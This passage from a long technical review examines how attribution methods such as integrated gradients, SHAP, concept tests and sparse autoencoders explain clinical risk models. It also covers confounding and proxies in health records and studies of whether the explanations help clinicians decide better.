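A developer who knows more about the model's structure than that it is a neural network can make some of the inferences the theorem rules out. If the logit is a weighted sum of the features, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight, which shows how the logit responds to any small change in that feature. If the developer has constrained the model so that risk never falls as creatinine rises, the direction of creatinine's effect is known without computing a score.

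A limit on how quickly the model's slope can change also helps. If the slope of a one-feature model can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, a score of +2.5 over a distance of 2 means an average slope of 1.25, and the slope at the patient's value must be within 1 of that average. It is therefore at least 0.25, so the output is rising there. The limit rules out the curve that peaks at 1.5, because its slope jumps from 2 to −1. In practice, few published clinical networks come with a proven limit of this kind, and the curvature of a large network is hard to bound.

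Scores can still be useful as leads, even when they don't prove anything on their own. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This looked wrong, so they examined the network's architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about their bonds.

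The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues against what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on explanation methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. It accepts many criticisms of these methods but treats them mainly as guidance for future research. The argument is reasonable for exploratory work, where a developer follows a score with further checks, but less persuasive on a ward, where a clinician has one specific question and will probably not check further.

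### Asking the model directly

A developer can answer questions the scores leave open by running the model with other feature values. In the example with the peak at 1.5, lowering the feature from 2 to 1.5 raises the logit from 2.5 to 3. Lowering it further brings the logit back to 2.5 at 1.25 and down to 2 at 1. Whether a lower value means a lower risk therefore depends on how much lower it is. Plotting the logit at 21 values between 0 and 2 would show the whole curve and take 21 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend that users define their question concretely and then evaluate the model repeatedly to answer it.

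Answering questions about many features at once takes more runs of the model. A developer might ask in what proportion of small, realistic changes to a patient's record the predicted risk would fall. She would need about 9,600 randomly altered records to estimate a proportion near one half to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This is feasible for one patient on most networks, but repeating it for a whole cohort would take a lot of computation.

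A counterfactual search starts from the desired prediction and works back to inputs that would produce it. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that a counterfactual shows only which features to change and, unlike SHAP scores, doesn't by itself rank the features. If a hospital sends an alert when risk exceeds 50%, a clinician could ask how low creatinine would have to be for the alert to stop. For the patient at the start of this section, the answer is 1.21 in the additive model, 1.39 in the interaction model and 1.46 in the threshold model, although all three give her the same scores.

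In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) applied occlusion to a recurrent network that predicts kidney injury 48 hours ahead. Occlusion, a basic kind of direct query, removes one feature at a time and measures how the output changes. They also computed the plain gradient and published the top 15 features by each method, averaged over patients and time.

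The occlusion and gradient lists barely overlap. The top feature by occlusion is the recorded use of a warming blanket, and the top feature by gradient is a prescription for a vitamin supplement given to people with kidney disease. Mincu and colleagues say that urea nitrogen and creatinine are in both rankings, but only creatinine appears in both of the lists they print. The occlusion list includes the fact that creatinine was measured, while the gradient list includes its value. Of the 15 features in the occlusion list, 14 record the presence of an entry and one is a measured value.

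Removing an entry and nudging a number are different changes, so these rankings may disagree. Mincu and colleagues add that nobody had closely studied how either method behaves on records that are mostly empty and mix numbers with yes-or-no entries. Direct queries also have the same weakness as deletion tests, since they can produce a record that no real patient could have.

### Measuring interactions

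A developer can measure the interaction between creatinine and heart rate with four runs of the model, changing neither feature, each one separately, and both together:

$$I = F(2, 1) - F(0, 1) - F(2, 0) + F(0, 0)$$

In the interaction model this is $1.1 + 2.5 + 1.0 - 3.0 = 1.6$, exactly the amount that IG split between the two scores. In the additive and threshold models it is 0. A plot for this patient could then show 2.0 for creatinine alone, 0.5 for heart rate alone and 1.6 for the two together, instead of 2.8 and 1.3. From that plot, a clinician could see that a fast heart rate raises this model's predicted risk much more in someone with poor kidney function.

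The 402 preoperative features in the Florida network form 80,601 pairs, so a developer would have to limit the search, perhaps to the 45 pairs among the ten highest-scoring features. That limited search can miss a pair whose effects cancel elsewhere in the model. When a model has more than two features, the result for a pair also depends on whether the other features stay at their baseline values or at the patient's.

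Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. The additive model has no interaction in its logit, but the same four runs give probabilities of 75%, 15%, 45% and 5%, which is an interaction of 19 percentage points. A paper that reports that two risk factors "interact" in its model therefore has to state whether the interaction is in the logit or the probability.

### Testing for concepts that clinicians define

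Doctors often think in terms of states, such as infection or dehydration, that no single input represents. Mincu and colleagues looked for such states inside their kidney-injury network, which receives 70,770 features for each hour of a hospital stay. They adapted testing with concept activation vectors, a method from image recognition.

To represent the concept of antibiotic treatment, a stand-in for bacterial infection, Mincu and colleagues selected admissions in which a patient with normal kidney function received an antibiotic and later developed a kidney injury. They matched these with admissions that had a kidney injury but no antibiotic beforehand. They then ran both groups through the network, recorded the activity in each internal layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, the direction that separates the groups represents the concept.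 Finally, they measured the slope of the network's output in that direction, which shows whether moving the internal state towards "antibiotics" would raise the predicted risk.

On artificial data with two planted concepts, the method behaved as it should, and only the concept that determined the outcome had a clear effect on the prediction. The results on real records from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, were weaker:

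- Kidney injury itself, which they included as a check, had a consistently positive effect.
- Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, had a small and less consistent effect.
- The classifiers for antibiotics were right only 61–65% of the time, which was still better than chance, and the concept influenced the predictions.
- The patient's sex, which was not among the inputs, could not be detected reliably.

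Concept analysis could help a developer investigate false alarms. In one case, the network raised a false alarm at about the time a patient received an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and its internal state moved towards the painkiller concept at the same moment. A list of inputs might have included the drug, but the concept analysis suggests that the network was responding to the patient as it would to others who had taken the drug before a kidney injury.

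The evidence is still correlational. A classifier trained on patients who took antibiotics may pick up fever, age or ward type, and Mincu and colleagues matched the groups on only a few such characteristics. They also warn that a developer might keep adjusting the examples until the expected concept appears, and that failing to detect sex as a concept doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it, since the examples may have been too varied or the time window wrong. A hospital checking a model for bias can't rely on a negative result from this test.

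### Finding features inside the network

Researchers can also look for internal patterns without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of the model's internal states as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, also called a feature, will correspond to something a person can recognise.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to FlatASCEND, a transformer that processes a patient's history as a sequence of coded events. The autoencoder represented each internal state of 384 numbers using a dictionary of 3,072 entries, with only 16 active at a time. Near the input, almost half the entries responded to a single kind of event. In a deeper layer, the average entry responded to about 30 kinds.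 The deeper-layer entry that was the strongest single predictor of death responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, but also to a high white cell count. Another responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which keep ventilated patients sedated.

Some of the deeper layer's entries look like clinical ideas that a list of inputs could not express. But when Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder with three random seeds, only 21% of that layer's entries recurred, so they describe individual entries as illustrations rather than stable findings.

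Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether the entries do what their names suggest. Warfarin slows clotting and raises a blood measure called INR, and the model had partly learned this link. The researchers switched off or weakened the entries that respond to high INR and measured whether the link weakened. In three of four experiments, the effect was 1.8 to 3.1 times the average effect of the same number of random entries, but in one of those three the link grew stronger. All four results fell within the range that random entries produced.

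The dictionary also loses information. Sainsbury and colleagues used a simple regression to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data in MIMIC-IV. AUROC was 0.914 with the network's original internal states as input, 0.836 with the dictionary entries, and 0.864 with plain counts of the events in the record. On a second intensive-care dataset the gap was much smaller, with 0.871 for the dictionary and 0.880 for the original states. Where the gap is large, an account of the model based on the dictionary leaves out information that helps the model predict.

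Yeo and colleagues designed their autoencoder for hospital data, so that each dictionary entry has time windows and a short list of variables. Their entries were more reproducible, with 77% overlap in the variables after they retrained the whole system. Switching off entries in order of importance worsened predictions more than switching them off in random order. In the deletion tests, their method beat IG on four of the five networks. On the fifth, IG scored about four times as high, apparently because that network mixes information about different variables too thoroughly for the dictionary to separate.

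Yeo and colleagues also used a language model to turn the dictionary entries into written explanations, and used another to compare these with explanations based on IG. The second model rated the dictionary version higher for reasoning about clinical concepts in 33 of 50 cases and the IG version higher in 15. On faithfulness, 24 cases were ties and the rest split 15 to 11. Four clinicians also tended to prefer the dictionary version on concepts and were nearly evenly divided on faithfulness. But when the researchers removed the names that a language model had given the entries, the dictionary version no longer had a clear advantage. Much of its advantage came from readable labels, which can make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

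*ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that analyse electrocardiograms, separately reports how well a dictionary reconstructs a network's internal states, whether single dictionary entries match clinical concepts, and whether the entries recur across seeds. It reports all three because a simple classifier may be able to extract a clinical variable from a network's internal state even if no small group of entries represents that variable. The networks it tested had different strengths on these measures, so a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

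### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and build readable ones instead. She reasons that an explanation matching the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured data with meaningful features.

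The first argument applies most directly to methods that build a simple imitation of the model. IG doesn't imitate the network, so its scores can be correct and still omit the rule that produced them. The difference hardly matters to a clinician who wants to know the rule. A readable model could show the rule directly. For example, if a model adds up one curve per feature, a doctor could see any threshold or peak in the curve for creatinine and ask whether a decline at high values reflects patients already on dialysis.

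A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Sainsbury and colleagues give a rough estimate of the difference by comparing a neural network with a readable model, a regression on event counts with one weight that anyone can inspect for each of a few hundred kinds of event. The regression's AUROC was 0.05 lower than that of the network's internal states on both intensive-care datasets. On outpatient records it was 0.015 lower, but with 41 deaths that difference is very uncertain. The regression is also a weak baseline because plain counts ignore timing, and a more carefully built readable model might close part of the gap.

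A model that is readable in principle can still be too complex to understand in practice. Nobody can take in a regression with 70,770 weights, and if two blood pressures are closely correlated, their weights can swap between training runs, just as attribution scores do. Rudin's advice is easy to follow for a kidney-injury model with twenty well-chosen inputs, and a developer who prefers a network should have to show what the extra complexity gains. To follow it with minute-by-minute signals from an operating room, a developer first has to reduce them to a few meaningful summaries, such as the number of minutes with low blood pressure, and the model can then use only the information in those summaries.

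## Causes, proxies and traces of care

A feature can raise a network's output because it causes the complication, because it is a sign of an illness that causes it, or because it records what staff did for a patient who worried them. IG can give all three kinds of feature the same positive score. Even a surgeon who knew exactly how a network uses creatinine, including every threshold and interaction, wouldn't know from that alone whether lowering a patient's creatinine would protect the patient's kidneys.

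### Are the top features "modifiable risk factors"?

Shickel and colleagues say in their abstract that IG identified "potentially modifiable risk factors" for each complication. But their top-feature lists are for the version of the network that runs at the end of surgery. By then, the operating-room signals have already been recorded, so a doctor could change them only for future patients.

The lists also leave out factors that Shickel and colleagues consider important. Their introduction gives smoking as an example of a modifiable risk factor, but none of the nine lists includes it. They write that low blood pressure during surgery increases the risk of kidney injury, yet the kidney-injury list includes no blood pressure readings.

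Peak inspiratory pressure is in eight of the nine lists. It is the highest pressure in the breathing circuit as the ventilator pushes in a breath. In a patient with healthy lungs, a breath of 500 ml might need 10 units of pressure to stretch the lungs, 5 to push air through the tubes, and 5 that the ventilator maintains between breaths, for a total of 20. The total would be 30 if the lungs were twice as stiff or the breath were twice as large. The gas that surgeons pump into the abdomen for keyhole surgery could also raise it to 30.

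The same pressure reading can therefore reflect lung disease, a ventilator setting that might itself injure the lungs, or the type of operation. Shickel and colleagues interpret high values mainly as signs of more severe illness. To show that lower pressure prevents complications, researchers would have to compare ventilator settings in similar patients, ideally by assigning the settings at random.

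Inspired oxygen, the top feature for long ventilation, is modifiable because the anaesthetist sets it. But anaesthetists usually raise it when a patient's blood oxygen falls. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a lung disease that is missing from their records. Whatever oxygen they receive, 30% of these patients and 5% of the others will need long ventilation. Anaesthetists give high oxygen to 90% of the patients with the disease and 10% of the rest.

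| Oxygen setting | Patients | With lung disease | Long ventilation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 260 | 180 | 58 | 22% |
| Low | 740 | 20 | 42 | 6% |

A network that received only the oxygen setting would learn these two risks. With low oxygen as the baseline, IG would correctly give the high setting a score of +1.56 on the logit scale, and a deletion test would confirm that the network relies on the setting. Lowering the oxygen would reduce the predicted risk from 22% to 6% but would not prevent any cases of long ventilation, and it could endanger a real patient with failing lungs.

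Serum creatinine, the top feature for kidney injury, is a sign of illness because it builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Poor kidney function may well cause further injury, but creatinine itself does not, and dialysis lowers it without repairing the kidneys. Doctors also diagnose acute kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine, so this feature and the outcome are partly the same measurement.

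### How care leaves traces in a record

*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, reports that staff take blood for routine tests early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A test at another hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. The review warns that hospital routines can be mistaken for biological rhythms. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work found that it arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often.

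Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how much information such traces contain. They studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006, and compared how well a test's result and the timing of its order predicted three-year survival. Timing was more accurate for 118 of the 174 tests in this comparison (68%). The data are old and come from one city, but timing may be informative elsewhere too, because clinicians everywhere order tests for a reason.

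A network can use the timing of tests even if no input is called "timing". APRICOT-M, the intensive-care network, receives each laboratory result as a time, a code for the test and a value. Lactate is among its top features, and doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect a patient is going into shock. Lactate's score may therefore partly reflect the doctor's suspicion. To separate this from the effect of the result itself, a developer could leave the test in the record, replace its result with a normal one and see how much of the effect remains.

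Billing codes can distort comparisons between treatments. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, a 2025 paper on estimating treatment effects from health records, gives an example from sepsis care. Albumin costs more than salt solutions, so patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients given salt solutions, only the most severe cases get the code. Comparing only patients with the code therefore makes albumin look better than it is. A network trained on those patients could learn that albumin lowers risk, and IG would then give albumin a negative score.

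### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One rule-based model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

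Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data with a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The data had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model's AUROC was 0.857 on the 4,352 test patients, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. A missing urea nitrogen result also lowered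 the predicted risk, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

Test-set accuracy can't reveal this problem, because the test patients with asthma received the same intensive care. In a talk on the model, Caruana (2022) said it was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. If a hospital used it to decide whom to admit, patients with asthma could lose the care that had kept their risk low.

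If a network had learned this pattern, IG would faithfully give asthma a negative score. A doctor who saw the minus sign might object, but many top-ten lists show only absolute scores. A doctor who saw "asthma" on such a list of predictors of death from pneumonia would probably find it reassuring, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

### How plausible stories protect a list

Shickel and colleagues write that their lists are consistent with medical knowledge, experience and evidence. They usually offer a reason when an expected feature is missing. For example, they call the absence of body mass index from the wound list unexpected, but add that other features on the list relate to known risk factors, including malnutrition, long operations, blood loss and anaemia. The list includes albumin, which can be low in malnourished patients, and the duration of surgery, but not blood loss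 or any measurement of red blood cells.

For sepsis, the researchers say one might expect fever, a high white cell count and low blood pressure, but none of these is among the top features. They suggest that these signs may appear only later, after surgery, and that tissue damage without infection can also cause them. To support heart rate's first place, they cite research on heart rate variability. That research mostly concerns small differences in the time between beats, which a network can't detect from one heart rate value per minute.

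Any of these explanations except the last could be correct. But if researchers can explain both the features that appear and the ones that don't, no list could count as evidence against the network. Before running IG, a developer can avoid this problem by asking clinicians to write down the features they expect and the direction of each effect. The developer could also show surgeons the sepsis and wound lists without their titles and ask which is which. The lists share seven features, so a surgeon might find either list plausible for either complication.

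### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Caruana's team believes the 1990s neural network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk of death. Nobody knew this at the time because the rule-based model had no such rules, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. IG did not exist then, but a later experiment tested whether methods like it can expose an unknown shortcut.

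In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on shortcuts they had added to hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital's tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto images of children who had not reached puberty. A model counted as relying on a shortcut if adding it to images from other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class associated with the shortcut. For a normal model, no more than 10% could change this way.

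They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. These are the results for IG on images with the tag:

| Model | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but highlighted it almost as much for the knee and dog models that did not. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would therefore have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

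Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of model on images without the tag, to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, because the similarity for IG was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they classify as weak. But a developer normally has no clean model for comparison and couldn't tell which differences came from a shortcut.

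Their experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence, although it didn't include IG. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale of 1 to 5. Without a warning about shortcuts, those who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations gave it 3, so they were more cautious but did not reject it. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for participants who saw explanations from a method that tests for named concepts, but stayed at 3 for those who saw attribution maps.

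*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation. Even if an explanation contains traces of a shortcut, a person still has to notice them.

Both papers are about testing explanations in general, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings on images apply to other data, such as time series. Some shortcuts in a health record should be easier to spot, because a feature such as "scheduled operating room" has a name. The asthma shortcut is harder to spot, because the feature looks medically sensible and the intensive care that explains the shortcut comes after the prediction.

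### ZIP code, surgeon and race

ZIP code is in five of the Florida lists, those for long ventilation, wound complications, sepsis, blood clots and death. It must be a proxy, a feature that predicts an outcome because it stands in for something else. The hospital's data system uses ZIP codes to find the distance to the hospital and to look up neighbourhood characteristics in the US Census. A high score could therefore reflect poverty, or it could reflect distance if patients who travel far to a university hospital tend to need more difficult operations.

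The attending surgeon appears in four of the lists. This feature could be a proxy for surgical skill, the choice of patients, or how thoroughly a surgical team records complications.

Race is among the top features of APRICOT-M. Contreras and colleagues suggest that social determinants of health may be one reason and leave the question to future studies. Another possible reason is that the outcomes partly reflect doctors' treatment decisions. The network is trained to classify patients as unstable when they receive treatments such as ventilation or dialysis. If doctors started these treatments later in one group of equally ill patients, the network could learn to classify that group as more stable.

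A high rank for race or ZIP code is a good reason to investigate. A hospital could compare error rates and calibration between groups, change the feature and rerun the network, retrain the network without it, and check whether the outcome means the same thing for everyone. These checks need enough patients. Contreras and colleagues compared accuracy by race in their larger cohorts, but their prospective cohort had only 215 patients, and some groups had no deaths or no changes in stability to predict.

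A high rank for race doesn't by itself show discrimination. Pulse oximeters, for example, tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so a network could use race to correct the reading and make its predictions more accurate for Black patients.

A network can treat patients unfairly by race even when race is absent from its list of top features. Race is in none of the nine Florida lists, where the smallest score is 0.019. Suppose the network added 0.07 to the logit of every African American patient, which raises the predicted odds by about 7%. These patients account for 13.6% of the test operations, so with an average-patient baseline, the mean absolute score would be about 0.016. That is too low for any of the lists if the published scores are averages of this kind on the logit scale. The network could also pick up race indirectly through ZIP code.

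Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* that a model can have similar error rates in two groups and still reach its decisions differently in each. To measure this, they run IG on each person twice, once per group, using as the baseline the average of that group's members who have the same outcome as the person. They rescale the two sets of scores and treat a large difference between them as a sign that how the model reaches its decisions depends on the group.

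But a patient's attribution scores can differ between group baselines even if the model applies one formula to everyone. For example, if a model adds creatinine and heart rate, a patient with values of 2 and 1 gets scores of 2 and 1 when the baseline is a group whose averages are both 0. She gets scores of 1 and 1 when the baseline is a group with an average creatinine of 1 and an average heart rate of 0. The difference comes from the groups' average creatinine, so a hospital would still have to find out why the averages differ and whether using creatinine is justified.

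### Causal integrated gradients

Ordinary IG gives a score of zero to a feature that affects the output only through another feature. Suppose a network's logit is half the patient's standardised heart rate. Blood loss is also an input and raises heart rate, but the network does not use it. If a patient has a value of 2 for both features and the baseline is zero, IG gives heart rate a score of 1.0 and blood loss a score of 0.

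*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the calculation to credit earlier causes. The developer supplies a causal graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows run from each feature to the features it affects. A second model is then trained to predict each feature from its direct causes. If this model predicts that heart rate rises by 0.8 for each unit of blood loss, then bleeding accounts for 1.6 of the patient's heart rate value of 2. Blood loss now receives an indirect score of 0.8, and heart rate receives only 0.2, for the part that bleeding doesn't explain. The scores still sum to 1.0.

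The scores depend on the direction of the arrow. If the developer drew it from heart rate to blood loss, heart rate would get 1.0 again and blood loss 0, even though the network, the patient and the data would be the same. You can't tell from the scores which graph is right.

Michiels and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none of which used patient records:

- On artificial data, they gave the method the true causal relationships. For features with no causes of their own, its rankings almost perfectly matched the true effects on the model's output.
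- On simulated gene activity with a known regulatory network, it was better than the other methods at finding the genes that drove the simulation.
- On real blood cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, they had only an approximate graph from a database. The method ranked the genes that control the response higher than IG did, while IG ranked genes whose activity had changed higher.

They also damaged the graph on purpose. Adding false arrows did little harm, but removing or reversing true ones made the results worse.

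A causal graph for surgery would be hard to draw. Low blood oxygen leads the anaesthetist to raise the inspired oxygen, which raises blood oxygen, and the method doesn't allow loops. Treating every minute as a separate feature would remove the loop, but twelve signals over three hours would become 2,160 features, and someone would have to justify the arrows between them. The method also tends to move credit to the start of the causal chain. In a hospital record, the credit could go to age or ZIP code, which a surgeon can't change.

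Even with a correct graph of the inputs, the scores wouldn't show what causes a complication, because they still divide up the network's prediction. In the earlier oxygen example, the lung disease was missing from the records, so it couldn't appear in a graph of the inputs. Causal integrated gradients would give the high oxygen setting the same +1.56 as ordinary IG, although changing the setting had no effect on who needed long ventilation.

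## What happens when clinicians see the top features

Clinicians who like a list of top features may not understand it, and even those who do may not make better decisions. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether clinicians like an explanation or trust a model more after seeing it. To find out whether clinicians decide better, researchers need cases with known answers and a comparison group that sees only the prediction. Many developers do neither. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all and only 11% asked healthcare professionals for feedback.

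### Liking the chart

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts worsening heart failure from seven blood values. Each person saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an "anchor", which is an if-then rule listing conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked its colours and bars, which they could read quickly. Ten found the anchor, which used two blood values, too simple to tell them anything new.

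Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveying 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. They used a recurrent network, trained with Kotula and colleagues' procedure, to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw integrated gradients (IG) scores, counterfactuals and anchors for five synthetic patients, and their written comments were most positive about IG. Thirty of the 39 preferred to see only the top few features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation together.

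Physicians rated explanations as more important after the survey than before it, but nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which leave less room for an explanation to affect what they do. The ratings may be too favourable because, of the 62 people who started the survey, those who found the explanations useless may have been less likely to finish it.

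### Understanding the chart

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 people, introducing each chart before asking about it. Seven were still unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as its axis or units. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation usually cleared up the confusion, but on a ward there may be nobody to give one. Six people misread the counterfactual table, taking its three alternative scenarios for a sequence over time.

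Some misunderstandings remained after the introduction. When the interviewers asked what the SHAP chart showed about how reliable the prediction was, nine people gave favourable answers. But a SHAP chart doesn't show how often the model is right, and a badly trained model would produce equally neat bars.

Brown and colleagues asked survey participants to rate their own understanding from −2 (strong disagreement that they understood) to +2 (strong agreement), but did not check whether they had understood correctly. IG averaged 0.88, counterfactuals 0.67 and anchors 0.66. When participants looked back at the end, the differences between the three were no longer significant.

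The IG charts were harder to read correctly than these ratings suggest. Brown and colleagues rescaled each patient's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the average score is +0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.020, a reading with a score of +0.005 becomes −0.25. The reading raised the predicted risk slightly, but a clinician would probably take the minus sign to mean it lowered the risk. The rescaled scores also no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline, which was the median of 100 training records.

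Data scientists also misread such charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two tools, one of which was SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too much. A clinician's claim to understand a chart is therefore weak evidence that she does. A better test would be to ask her what the chart implies, for example whether a bar of zero means that the model ignores the feature.

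### Trusting the model

Participants in the survey by Brown and colleagues also rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, on the same scale from −2 to +2. The averages were 0.54 for IG, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for anchors. After adjustment for differences between participants and cases, IG scored 0.17 higher than counterfactuals and 0.21 higher than anchors. Both differences are small, since one point on the scale separates "neutral" from "agree somewhat".

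More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. The model and an expert clinician both rated all five patients in the survey as high risk, so participants never saw a prediction they should have rejected. An explanation that made people trust every prediction, right or wrong, would have scored just as well. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who did not, but overruled the model's mistakes less often.

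Brown and colleagues also measured whether explanations changed clinicians' minds. Before seeing any explanation, participants ranked the five features that they thought showed the patient was at risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed 0.81 positions on average after IG, 0.68 after anchors and 0.54 after counterfactuals. These revisions are firmer evidence than a rating because participants had to act. However, the IG charts showed the top five features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the anchor rule, so they gave participants more features to react to. The survey also had no correct ranking, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

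Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by giving some doctors a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a control for a system that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. If doctors become as confident with a shuffled list as with the real one, having a list reassures them regardless of its content.

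### Making better decisions

The most direct test of IG with doctors is *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019). Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without help, with the network's predicted grades, or with the grades and an IG heat map. Both kinds of help made them more likely to find disease that needed attention, but the heat map added little to the grades. For patients without the disease, doctors were less accurate with the heat map than without help. One possible reason is that IG always divides the output among the pixels, so even a healthy retina can have highlighted spots that a doctor then tries to explain.

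*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They read the scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding the heat map produced no further significant gain. Because the order was fixed, practice or a second look may explain part of the improvement. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

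*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The study randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with heat maps (226) or without them (231). Each participant judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as linking old age to pneumonia.

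The heat maps revealed the model's bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still made errors by following the model. They did 2.3 percentage points better with the heat maps than without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero, a small harm, or a useful gain that still leaves most of the damage caused by the biased model.

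| Study | Measure | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Share of moderate or worse disease found | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Neurosurgeons in the 2026 review | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

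In every row, the prediction changed performance more than the explanation did. All these explanations were heat maps on images, though. A top-feature list might do better because it names what the model used, such as age, which a clinician may not recognise from a highlighted patch of bone.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports an experiment that used a format closer to a top-feature list. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For different patients, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple display of feature importance. The AI recommendation shifted their doses, but adding feature importance did not shift them further.

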